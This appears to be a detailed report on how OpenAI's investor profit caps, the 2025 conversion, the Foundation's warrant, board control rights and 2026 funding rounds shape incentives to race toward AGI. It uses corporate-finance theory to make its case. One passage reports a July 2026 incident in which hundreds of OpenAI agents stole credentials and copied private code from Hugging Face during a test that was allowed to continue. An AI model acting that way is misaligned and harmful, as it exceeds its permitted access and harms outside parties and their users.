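In the original example, the cap has to be below $80 billion to change the investor's mind. At $80 billion, a 50 percent chance of reaching the cap is worth $40 billion, the same as the careful path. With a $60 billion cap, the investor would want a 67 percent chance of winning before racing, compared with 40 percent with no cap.

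OpenAI's caps seem to have done little to make investors cautious about ordinary business decisions in the early years. In January 2023 the company was worth about $29 billion, and its holders could collect about $275 billion under the caps.

A profit cap can change which bets on AGI an investor prefers, because that preference depends on the size of the possible payouts, not on what the company is worth today. Consider an investor who receives 10 percent of whatever the company pays out. The careful path pays out a certain $100 billion, while the race has a 10 percent chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. Without a cap, the investor expects $10 billion from the careful path and $50 billion from the race, and strongly prefers the race. If the investor's return is capped at $30 billion, the expected return from the race falls to $3 billion, and the investor prefers the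 certain $10 billion.

By October 2025, OpenAI's valuation was well above the total its investors could collect, so the caps had started to matter for more of its decisions. OpenAI removed the caps at about the time they might have made its investors more careful. The escalator would have undone some of this effect anyway. A $30 billion cap that rises by 20 percent a year passes $80 billion after six increases, and the investor in the original example would then want to race again.

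### Investors as lenders

Economists have studied a similar conflict between a company's owners and its lenders. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why entrepreneurs don't put in a tiny amount of their own money and borrow the rest. They answered that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to try things that would probably fail but would pay enormously if they worked. The owner would keep most of any gains, while the lenders would bear most of any losses. Jensen and Meckling compared this behavior, which economists now call risk-shifting, to playing poker with borrowed money.

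In their model, the owner chooses between two projects that cost the same and pay the same on average, but one has a wider range of outcomes. Lenders can receive at most what the company owes them. The owner gets the rest, which is like an option to buy the company from the lenders for the amount of the debt. A wider range of outcomes makes this option more valuable and the debt less valuable. An owner who borrows for the safe project can therefore profit by switching to the risky one, and may do so even if the risky project is worth less overall. Lenders who expect this will pay less for the debt, so the owner bears the cost.

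Near their caps, OpenAI's investors were in the lenders' position and the charity was in the owner's. Suppose all the investors have terms like those in the original example, so that together they can collect $300 billion and the charity gets everything else:

| | Careful path | Race, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All investors | $300 billion | $150 billion |
| Charity, old claim | $100 billion | $350 billion |
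| Charity, 26 percent of the shares | $104 billion | $130 billion |

In purely financial terms, the charity's old claim gave it the strongest incentive of anyone at OpenAI to gamble. It would have gained from racing with only a 15 percent chance of winning, even though racing at those odds would be worth $150 billion on average and the careful path $400 billion. With its new shares, it needs a 40 percent chance to gain from racing, like every other shareholder.

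Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that most organizations limit most participants' risk by promising them fixed payments or payments tied to specific measures of performance. Whoever has a right to what remains bears the rest of the risk. OpenAI's 2019 structure gave that right to its nonprofit, the only party with a legal duty to put humanity's interests ahead of profit.

That was a reasonable choice if the charity's directors took their duty seriously. They had no personal right to the charity's money, unlike the owner in Jensen and Meckling's model, who keeps the gains. But a board that confused the charity's mission with the size of its endowment would have had a strong reason to take risks. The conversion reduced this danger at the charity but gave investors more reason to gamble. OpenAI says the result aligns long-term incentives, since all shareholders now gain or lose in proportion.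 It does align them, but in favor of the race, which uncapped investors prefer.

Caution among capped investors isn't always good for the public either. In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling consider the reverse of risk-shifting, in which lenders have enough power to force a company into projects that are too safe, which can reduce its total value. In the example, the capped investors would give up a race worth $500 billion on average for a guaranteed $400 billion. Their caution costs the charity $250 billion on average if the only danger in the race is that OpenAI goes out of business, but the charity should welcome that caution if the danger is a catastrophe.

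The old claim could also have led the charity to undervalue modest projects. Jensen and Meckling describe the economist Stewart Myers's finding that a company with debt may turn down a profitable investment because the gains would go to its lenders. At OpenAI, a low-risk product that earned $50 billion while investors were far below their caps would have brought the charity only about $1 billion. A board that cared only about the endowment would have preferred a long shot at AGI.

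A cap affects who invests as well as what they want. Jensen and Meckling mention a suggestion by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that companies sell bonds to pessimists and shares to optimists. Suppose a skeptic and a believer agree that OpenAI will pay out $300 billion on average, and that a 10 percent claim is capped at $30 billion. The skeptic expects exactly $300 billion, so the claim is worth $30 billion with or without the cap. The believer expects a 10 percent chance of $3 trillion and a 90 percent chance of nothing, so the claim is worth $30 billion without the cap and only $3 billion with it.

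OpenAI's caps were therefore least attractive to the investors who believed most strongly in AGI. Removing them probably made OpenAI more attractive to investors like SoftBank that are betting on superintelligence. These investors might prefer racing to proceeding carefully even if racing had no better average outcome, simply because they think the prize is larger than other people do.

### Release dates, prices and rivals

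The same reasoning applies to decisions about when to release AGI. Suppose OpenAI could make $1,000 billion by releasing an AGI system now, but with a 10 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the company. Another year of testing would remove the danger, but rivals would take some of the market in the meantime and OpenAI would make $850 billion. An uncapped investor with a 10 percent share would get $90 billion on average from releasing now and $85 billion from waiting. With a $30 billion cap, the investor would get $27 billion on average from releasing now and $30 billion from waiting.

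However, the capped investor would accept only a short delay. Someone who requires a return of 10 percent a year values $30 billion next year at about $27.3 billion today, slightly more than the $27 billion from releasing now. If the testing took two years, the capped investor would want an immediate release too. The escalator would have more than compensated for a one-year delay by raising the cap to $36 billion.

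Caps might have made the biggest difference to pricing. Suppose OpenAI could pay out $2 trillion over the years by charging as much as customers will pay for AGI, or $500 billion by making it cheap. Low prices would cost an uncapped investor with a 10 percent share $150 billion, while an investor capped at $30 billion would get the full $30 billion either way. Under the old terms, the charity would have borne the whole $1.5 trillion cost, and it could have decided that cheap AGI did more good than the grants it might have made with the money. With 26 percent of the shares, the charity would bear only $390 billion of the cost, but its board would now be imposing the other $1.1 trillion on investors and employees.

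If OpenAI had wanted to give the technology away entirely, investors who had already collected their full cap would have had no financial reason to object, but those still waiting for payment would have had plenty. The caps would therefore have made giving it away easier mainly after OpenAI had become very rich.

An exclusive deal would create the opposite temptation. A government or a large company might pay an extra $1 trillion to be the only customer with access to AGI. An uncapped investor entitled to a tenth of that would gain $100 billion, while one who had already reached a cap would gain nothing. OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI's goal was to put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, because he thought this much better than a few companies controlling superintelligence.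 OpenAI can still keep that promise, but caps would no longer limit how much money its investors gave up if it did.

The caps limited only some of what an investor could gain from exclusivity. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own products, so it could have reached its cap and still wanted to keep those models away from Google.

Caps could also have made it easier to keep the Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival. Under the Charter, a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. Suppose OpenAI is on the careful path in the original example and considers merging with such a rival in return for $300 billion of the combined profits. An uncapped investor with 10 percent would get $30 billion from the merger instead of $40 billion without it. The capped investor would get $30 billion either way, and so has no reason to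 object.

If OpenAI helps the rival for free, the capped investor loses $30 billion and will probably object too, which is presumably why OpenAI warned investors in 2019 that a merger could mean "reduced or zero payouts". But caps limit the cost of compensating them. A rival could have fully compensated all the investors in the example for $300 billion, however much AGI turned out to be worth. There is no such limit for uncapped shareholders, since they could always argue that OpenAI might have won.

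It is also unclear whether OpenAI still intends to step aside. Its 2026 principles don't repeat the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected to work at times with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do that while still competing to build AGI. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, but that the company had given little public indication of how it regarded the promise. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain noted that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

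In all of these cases, caps work by making investors indifferent to what happens to money above the cap. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the capped investors in the example would collect $300 billion and have no financial reason to care whether the other $1.7 trillion went to vaccines or to a private army for its chief executive. They would stop opposing terrible plans as well as generous ones. Uncapped shareholders at least have a reason to complain if managers waste the money.

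### Harm that investors don't pay for

When the race fails in these examples, OpenAI pays out nothing and investors lose what they might have earned. But the people who would suffer most from an AI catastrophe may own no part of OpenAI. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's other debts. Jensen and Meckling write that limited liability "does not eliminate the basic risk, it merely shifts it". They were discussing lenders, who can charge a higher interest rate in return for taking on that risk, whereas a stranger whose hospital loses power in an AI-driven cyberattack has no chance to negotiate beforehand.

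If shareholders did have to pay, many would change their minds. Suppose the uncapped investor in the original example owed a tenth of any damage a failed race did to the public. The race would stop being attractive once the damage exceeded $200 billion, which is small compared with many of the disasters people worry about from AGI.

Capped investors prefer careful development to a race only because a failed race would lose them money. If a disaster hurt the public but left OpenAI's profits intact, or happened after investors had been paid up to their caps, capped investors would have no more financial reason to prevent it than uncapped shareholders do.

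The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small example. About 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code, according to Not For Private Gain. Hugging Face bore much of the immediate harm, yet OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November. It might have risen further without the attack, and California's lawsuit could make OpenAI's shareholders pay for some of the consequences. But OpenAI can't pay more than it has, and a very large catastrophe could do far more damage than the company is worth.

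Investors with money in many companies have a better reason to care. In the original example, a pension fund that owns 0.1 percent of OpenAI and $100 billion of other shares would gain $100 million on average from its OpenAI shares if OpenAI races instead of being careful. If a failed race also made its other shares fall by 0.2 percent, the fund would lose $200 million half the time, or $100 million on average, which would cancel the gain. With any larger fall, the fund should want OpenAI to be careful, even though its OpenAI shares have no cap.

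Such a fund probably also owns shares in Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It gains little if OpenAI beats them to AGI, because it loses on one company much of what it makes on another. It might welcome a slowdown by all of them. It might also welcome an end to price competition between them, which would be bad for everyone who wants cheap AGI.

This is a source of caution, but probably a weak one at OpenAI so far. SoftBank has made a very large bet on the company, many employees presumably have much of their wealth in its shares, and Microsoft's own business depends on AI. A stock market listing would bring in more pension funds and index funds, but even they would weigh a catastrophe only by how much it reduced the value of their investments. A portfolio can't lose more than 100 percent of its value, but for most people a disaster that destroyed the stock market would have worse consequences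 than losing their investments.

### Does the warrant reward speed?

The charity no longer holds the riskiest claim, but its warrant gives it a smaller stake of the same kind. The warrant's target is a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this target gives the charity a reason to favor speed when the public needs caution, and could bias its Safety and Security Committee's decisions about whether OpenAI may release a model.

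Jensen and Meckling's model supports part of this concern, since the warrant is also an option and gains value when the range of outcomes widens. Suppose OpenAI can either be worth $4 trillion in 2040 for certain, which is 8 times its value at the conversion, or race for a chance to be worth $10 trillion, which is 20 times that value, and be worth nothing if it loses. Suppose the warrant would also raise the charity's stake from 26 to 35 percent if OpenAI won the race. The table shows how likely a win must be for the charity to make more money on average by racing, if OpenAI paid out its whole value in 2040.

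| The charity's claim | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| Shares alone | 40 percent |
| Shares and warrant | 30 percent |
| Old claim, with caps fixed at $300 billion | 38 percent |
| Old claim, if only Microsoft's 2023 cap rises | 32 percent |
| Old claim, if all caps rise | close to zero |

The warrant makes the charity more willing to gamble than shares alone would. The old claim would have encouraged much more gambling than this combination if all the caps had risen, because the careful path would then have left the charity with almost nothing. With fixed caps, it would have encouraged less.

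The best argument from the warrant's defenders is that it can reward gambling without necessarily rewarding speed. If only the share price at expiration counts, the charity gains nothing from a boom in 2030 that ends in disaster by 2035, and it can gain from a delay now if that makes the company worth more in 2040. Even if OpenAI lost an entire year of growth, it could still meet the target by growing 17.9 percent a year for the remaining 14 years, rather than 16.6 percent for all 15.

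The target has also become easier to reach. In November 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a valuation 2.5 times the one at the conversion. The share price has risen by less than that because OpenAI has issued new shares, but it has probably at least doubled. From there, growth of 10 to 12 percent a year would be enough, and many large companies have managed that without taking unusual risks.

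The charity's directors also aren't supposed to consider the warrant when they make safety decisions. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, directors of OpenAI Group and members of the safety committee must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity is a shareholder, so this rule should cover its own profits too. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked to delay two model releases and had met no resistance. This is some evidence that it is willing to delay releases, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed when or why the committee made those requests.

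This is a good defense against the charge that the warrant rewards haste, but it leaves a concern about the years just before 2040. If the share price were then nine times its 2025 level, a safe plan that kept it there would earn the charity nothing from the warrant, while a gamble could earn it a great deal. The charity would be especially tempted to gamble if meeting the tenfold target let it buy shares at the 2025 price, because a small rise in the share price could then be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. And if a tenfold rise at any time within the 15 years were enough, as Not For Private Gain describes the rule, a brief boom would meet the target.

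The strength of these incentives depends on how many shares the warrant covers, which is undisclosed. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that investors also need this number to work out how much the warrant might dilute them.

### Evidence from companies that foundations own

No study isolates the effect of OpenAI's caps on how the company or its investors behaved, and one would be very hard to do. OpenAI is a single company, and its caps changed while its products, rivals and need for money were changing too. It also never paid out enough for anyone to reach a cap. The theory predicts that investors far below their caps will want growth. OpenAI's rapid expansion after ChatGPT is consistent with that prediction, but also with many other explanations.

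The closest evidence comes from research on foundation-owned companies in northern Europe, where foundations own all or part of many large companies, including Bosch, Carlsberg and Ikea. Other investors in these companies typically face no cap on their returns, so the research is more relevant to OpenAI since its conversion than to the capped company before it.

*Foundation ownership and firm growth* (Block and Fathollahi, 2022) compared 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 others of similar size in the same industries. In data from 2010 to 2019, sales of the foundation-owned companies grew 2.33 percent a year less on average, and the gap was widest among the fastest-growing companies. The study found no difference in how quickly the two groups added employees.

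The study attributes the gap to the foundations' desire to preserve their assets, most of which are usually in one company. Very fast growth can threaten a company's survival, for example by using up its cash, so a foundation has reason to avoid it. This explanation fits the data, but the study can't rule out that cautious founders are more likely to leave their companies to foundations. In that case, the companies might have grown slowly under any owner.

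Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that in Denmark, foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owners. They argue that a foundation is patient because nobody has a personal right to its profits or can demand dividends. The OpenAI Foundation also has no owners, so this reasoning applies to it reasonably well.

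A study of listed companies, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024), found that banks gave better loan terms to companies controlled by foundations than to those controlled by families or institutional investors. According to Jensen and Meckling's theory, lenders demand tougher terms if they expect a company's owners to gamble with the lenders' money. The better terms are therefore indirect evidence that banks expect less risk-shifting from foundations, although they could also be due to foundation-controlled companies having less debt.

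OpenAI differs from the companies in these studies, so it's hard to know how much of this caution to expect. Many European foundations exist mainly to keep a business alive, whereas OpenAI's exists to make sure AGI benefits humanity and has a warrant that rewards extreme growth. OpenAI's foundation also holds a small stake. Block and Fathollahi counted a company as foundation-owned if the foundation held at least 25 percent. OpenAI would have just qualified at the conversion, but it probably wouldn't now, after selling so many new shares. OpenAI also depends on outside investors for enormous sums, while a typical foundation-owned company can grow more slowly and fund itself.

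Those outside investors may not welcome a cautious owner. Block and Fathollahi describe an earlier study by Ann-Kristin Achleitner and colleagues, which found that a company's share price tended to rise when a foundation announced it would reduce its stake, but didn't react when a foundation announced it would buy more.

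## What power investors have over OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI's outside investors can't elect anyone to the company's board, so they can't replace the Foundation if they find it too cautious. Since the conversion they have had a vote on removing directors, but it is very hard to win. Their main source of power is still OpenAI's need for money, computing and staff. In November 2023 this need helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive.

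### Rights before the conversion

Until October 2025, the charity's board managed the business directly. Investors had no vote on that board and had accepted in writing that the mission came before their returns. An investor who wanted a profitable product released sooner therefore had little legal basis to complain.

Microsoft had more power than OpenAI's other investors. GeekWire reported that Microsoft executive Michael Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that Microsoft held effective approval rights over OpenAI's major corporate transactions. Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit business. That was probably after January 2023, when Microsoft's commitments reached $13 billion, since the first round had raised only about $100 million.

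These approval rights fall short of control, although Musk's lawyers argued otherwise. A veto over mergers doesn't let a company order the release of a model or the end of a research project, but the company can ask for something in return for its consent. When OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to the conversion, the deal included a contract to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported. That was nearly twice the value of Microsoft's new shares. Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud supplier.

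Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is weak evidence that the veto made no difference, because OpenAI had no reason to submit a deal it expected Microsoft to refuse.

The 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. According to Luciano-Adams, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. These engineers had no say over the board, but through them Microsoft could presumably learn about plans and problems long before other investors did.

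The table compares the main control rights under the two structures.

| Right | Before October 2025 | Since the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who governs the business | the charity's board | the Foundation alone |
| Removing directors | the charity's board | the Foundation, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote |
| Putting the mission first | on every decision | on safety and security |
| Approving a sale of the business | the charity and, in effect, Microsoft | the Foundation; it is unclear whether Microsoft kept a veto |
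| Halting the release of a model | the charity's board | a committee of the Foundation's board |

### The vote to remove a director

The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through Class N shares, which only it holds, and can remove directors by a simple decision of its own board. The company's certificate of incorporation also lets other shareholders remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, they need a two-thirds vote and can't remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

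The Foundation's ordinary shares count in this vote. At the conversion it had 26 percent of them, which left 74 percent for everyone else. If the Foundation opposes a removal, the whole two-thirds must come from that 74 percent, so about 90 percent of all other shares must favor it:

*support needed among other shares = (2/3) ÷ (1 − Foundation's fraction)*

A removal vote gets easier to win as the Foundation's stake shrinks. The second row of the table shows roughly what that stake was after the March 2026 funding round, if the Foundation bought none of the new shares. The last column shows how much of the company would have to side with the Foundation to defeat a removal.

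| Foundation's stake | Support needed among other shares | Extra votes that would defeat the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 90 percent | just over 7 percent of the company |
| 22 percent | 85 percent | just over 11 percent |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | just over 13 percent |
| 10 percent | 74 percent | just over 23 percent |

Microsoft's position is especially strong because other shareholders can't remove a director against the Foundation's wishes unless Microsoft joins them. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent at the conversion, so it and the Foundation together had 53 percent. Even if new share sales have since reduced both stakes by a seventh, the two still have about 45 percent, well above the third they need to defeat a removal.

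Even if all the shareholders agreed and won the vote, they could have removed only two directors in a year, because the limit was a third of the board and OpenAI Group had eight directors at the conversion. Removing a majority of five would have taken two years, with two directors removed at once, two more a year later and the fifth a year after that. The Foundation would have appointed every replacement and could have chosen people with the same views.

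The vote is therefore almost useless for taking over the board, but it could still pressure individual directors. Not For Private Gain warns that shareholders could use it against directors who seem too focused on the mission. A director who knows that Microsoft and SoftBank are both unhappy might compromise rather than face a public campaign, even one that would probably fail.

Some investors may also have special rights through preferred shares. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, with the preferred shares divided into several series. Investors who buy preferred shares in private companies often negotiate vetoes over decisions such as a sale of the company. OpenAI describes all its owners as holding the same type of traditional stock, which suggests it doesn't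 consider any differences between the shares important.

### What the attorneys general required

An investor can't bypass the Foundation's control by buying more shares. Even someone who bought every share the Foundation didn't own at the conversion would have had no right to appoint a director and only enough votes to remove two a year.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI protects this arrangement. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its material assets, change its stated mission, amend its governance guidelines or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create new shares that carry votes in director elections, with some exceptions for one class of common stock.

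Both attorneys general also required that directors consider only the mission on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee a critical decision maker on these matters. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or can halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors.

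On paper, these limits on investors are strong. If Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon all wanted OpenAI to release a model that the committee thought dangerous, the committee could block the release, and the company's directors could not legally overrule it for the sake of profit.

The attorneys general kept some power over OpenAI's decisions. The Foundation must give them at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a significant reduction in its Class N rights. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Senior company executives must also be available to meet with the state every quarter. But the notice requirement doesn't let the attorneys general block a change, so one who objected would probably have to go to court.

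The Foundation keeps its control rights only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares. Investors might therefore be able to gain control if OpenAI were about to run out of cash. They could offer to rescue it on condition that the Foundation surrender the shares, much as investors in 2024 and 2025 made their money conditional on the conversion. Nobody has publicly proposed this, and the Foundation's directors would have to explain how it served the mission. But the attorneys general might have only three weeks to examine the deal, and the directors could describe it as OpenAI's last chance to survive.

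### Where the mission-first rule stops

The Foundation's powers depend on its directors being willing to use them against the company, and almost all of those directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception at the time of the conversion. Transformer reported that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

Someone who sits on both boards has to approve a business plan as a director of OpenAI Group and then judge, as a director of the Foundation, whether the company's directors are doing a good job. The attorneys general required annual training on these separate duties. They also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

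The directors' independence is also open to question. OpenAI Group needs a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, argued that four of the eight directors in place at the conversion plausibly didn't qualify. Altman is an employee, and three others (Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo) run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity. Vélez and Vince also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

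Investors may want OpenAI to charge high prices, while customers want good models cheaply, but both may dislike a long delay before the next release. A board full of customers could therefore be slow to halt a lucrative model even without pressure from investors.

A weak Foundation may give Altman and his managers more freedom, including freedom to ignore investors. Not For Private Gain says that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering these powers as a defense against a hostile takeover by Musk, and that companies commonly use such powers to entrench founders.

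The scope of the mission-first rule is also unclear. The rule covers "safety and security issues", including everything the committee does, but OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of the phrase. The committee's powers come partly from an unpublished board resolution of September 2024. The rule clearly covers a decision to release a model that can write computer viruses, but it is less clear whether it covers a military contract, a cut to the budget for safety research or the pace at which OpenAI trains its next model.

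In the case of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own tests on 27 June 2026 but advised that it did not have to stop the test. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing within three days. These seem to be safety decisions under the memorandum, which covers the development of models as well as their release. But it isn't known whether anyone told the committee at the time, and there is no evidence that investors were involved in the decisions.

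The committee may also lack the means to find out what is happening at the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Still, the committee has formally delayed two releases, and Kolter testified that it caused other delays by asking for more information.

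Outside safety and security, directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. That covers most of what a company does, including pricing, advertising, acquisitions, computing contracts and, as Not For Private Gain notes critically, lobbying. Selling AGI cheaply, which could cost investors and employees more than a trillion dollars, would presumably be an ordinary pricing decision. The caps would have made investors indifferent to such a decision, but directors now have a legal reason to consider what investors would lose.

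Investors can influence even safety decisions, because OpenAI depends on their money to pursue its mission. The rule bars directors from considering shareholders' profits in these decisions, but a director can still believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals, and that it can stay ahead only by raising another $50 billion. If a long delay would lead investors to withhold that money, the director can vote for an early release without giving any weight to their returns. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument to California in 2025, when they wrote that the charity would achieve nothing by falling behind.

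### How investors without votes helped bring Altman back

The best test of whether formal rights matched practical power came in November 2023. The charity's board had complete authority over OpenAI, and investors had no vote. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, citing what it called a "consistent pattern of lying", a lack of candor and concerns about safety procedures. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

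Microsoft's most important move was to offer jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and any other employees who wanted to leave. By 18 November, its lawyers were preparing paperwork for a new company for them. Nadella testified that OpenAI's employees were planning to quit in large numbers, and that he didn't want other companies to recruit them or Altman to start a separate company.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft if the board did not resign. Microsoft's offer meant they could keep working together, at a company that already had access to OpenAI's models and the supercomputers to run them. Otherwise, they would have had to find new jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money, and many might have stayed. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the offer "changed the calculus" by making the threat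 to leave much more credible.

The board could have refused to reinstate Altman, but it would then have been in charge of a company with very few people, while most of the work it was supposed to oversee continued at Microsoft, which had no duty to put humanity first. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that bringing him back was the less harmful choice.

Employees also had money at stake. According to news reports at the time, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' stakes that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. For many employees, the sale would have been their first chance to turn much of their stake into cash. An employee who expected to sell $2 million worth could have lost most of that if the dismissal stood and the buyers withdrew.

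Formally, the charity had control here as well, since a company it wholly owned decided when employees could sell and to whom. But it couldn't make Thrive buy. The buyers wanted a share of the company that Altman and his staff were building, and without buyers, the charity's authority over sales was useless. Altman returned, and the sale went ahead a few months later.

No one can tell how much the money mattered to employees. Many were loyal to Altman, the board had explained itself badly, and it takes some courage to refuse to sign a letter that most colleagues have signed. But the sale gave employees the same financial interest as investors, who had no votes of their own at the time.

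Some investors also considered suing, according to a Reuters report from 20 November cited in Not For Private Gain. Their case would have been weak, because they had agreed that the board could put the mission ahead of their money. Even a weak lawsuit can trouble directors for years, but Altman returned before any investor sued. This was probably the least important of the three kinds of pressure.

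Microsoft then helped choose the new board. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. He testified that he mostly suggested general business leaders because he thought the challenge was the board's maturity, not safety. The outgoing board technically appointed its successors, as Taylor emphasized, but it needed an agreement that would bring the staff back, so a candidate Nadella rejected had little chance.

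Microsoft couldn't choose the board freely, since D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on it. Toner was on the losing side, so she had some reason to emphasize the outside pressure. But Nadella's own testimony supports the conclusion that Microsoft, which had no right to appoint OpenAI's directors, had a veto in practice over who they were.

The conversion did little to prevent a repeat of Altman's dismissal. If OpenAI Group's board dismissed him today, shareholders could remove a few directors at most, and the Foundation would pick their successors. Shareholders would again have much more influence by offering jobs to the staff or refusing to buy shares.

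Microsoft has less power than it had in 2023. Under the terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. But several other companies could now offer to hire OpenAI's staff, as Microsoft did in 2023. Anthropic is listed on the stock market and can pay people in shares they can sell, so OpenAI's staff would have good alternatives even if Microsoft didn't offer them jobs.

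### New money in 2026

OpenAI now has more large investors, and they are investing much larger sums. On 31 March 2026, it closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Together, the three companies accounted for 90 percent of the round.

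Amazon and Nvidia, like Microsoft, sell computing power and chips to AI companies, so an investment in OpenAI can pay off through those sales as well as through the share price. Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including infrastructure and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. Suppliers like these gain when OpenAI trains larger models and serves more customers, even if OpenAI makes no profit, which gives them a separate reason to oppose a slowdown.

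Amazon also made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The deal doesn't require OpenAI to go public, but until it reaches the milestone, delaying a listing also delays a payment as large as OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026.

OpenAI delayed its listing despite Amazon's condition. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the March round gave the company flexibility over when to list, Dina reported. If the condition had let Amazon control the timing, OpenAI would probably have listed in 2026, so the condition has so far looked more like an incentive to list than a requirement.

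Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026, and OpenAI began early talks about another private round valuing it at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors offered $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The current price of $1.25 trillion is much closer to the investors' offer.

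The lower price dilutes existing owners only slightly more. If OpenAI raises $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, the buyers get about 1.6 percent of the company, compared with 1.3 percent at $1.5 trillion. The bigger risk for OpenAI is that investors won't buy at any price. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) relayed the Financial Times' view that OpenAI's ability to raise cash was a core concern, second only to its valuation. The article also reported that one financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. OpenAI has extended the deadline for investors to commit.

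How much power this gives investors depends on how soon OpenAI will run out of money. The company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information. At that rate, the $11 billion it has raised in the current round would last about three months, and the full $20 billion a little over five.

The March round was much larger. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, it comes to $87 billion, enough for almost two years at the 2026 rate if investors pay all of it promptly. OpenAI could therefore probably refuse an unreasonable demand today. But it needs more each year. In October 2025, Obsolete reported that OpenAI projected using $115 billion through 2029, and the 2026 figure alone is about 40 percent of that. If spending keeps rising and its backers stay reluctant, OpenAI could be in a much weaker position by 2028.

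Existing investors also depend on OpenAI. The same adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with them to complete the current round. SoftBank, which had committed $64.6 billion by February, is among those expected to take part again. If OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank could lose far more than a further investment would cost, so its threat to walk away isn't very credible. New investors have no stake to lose if they refuse, so they may have more bargaining power per dollar than the companies that already own much of OpenAI.

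Investors have reportedly bargained over price and amount, but there are no reports that they asked for board seats, earlier releases or a smaller role for the safety committee. They may have done so privately, or they may not have needed to, because OpenAI's managers know they will have to raise money again and can guess what investors want to see. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown more than 70 percent in a single quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers. Having to produce numbers like these every few months gives the company a reason to favor products that sell quickly.

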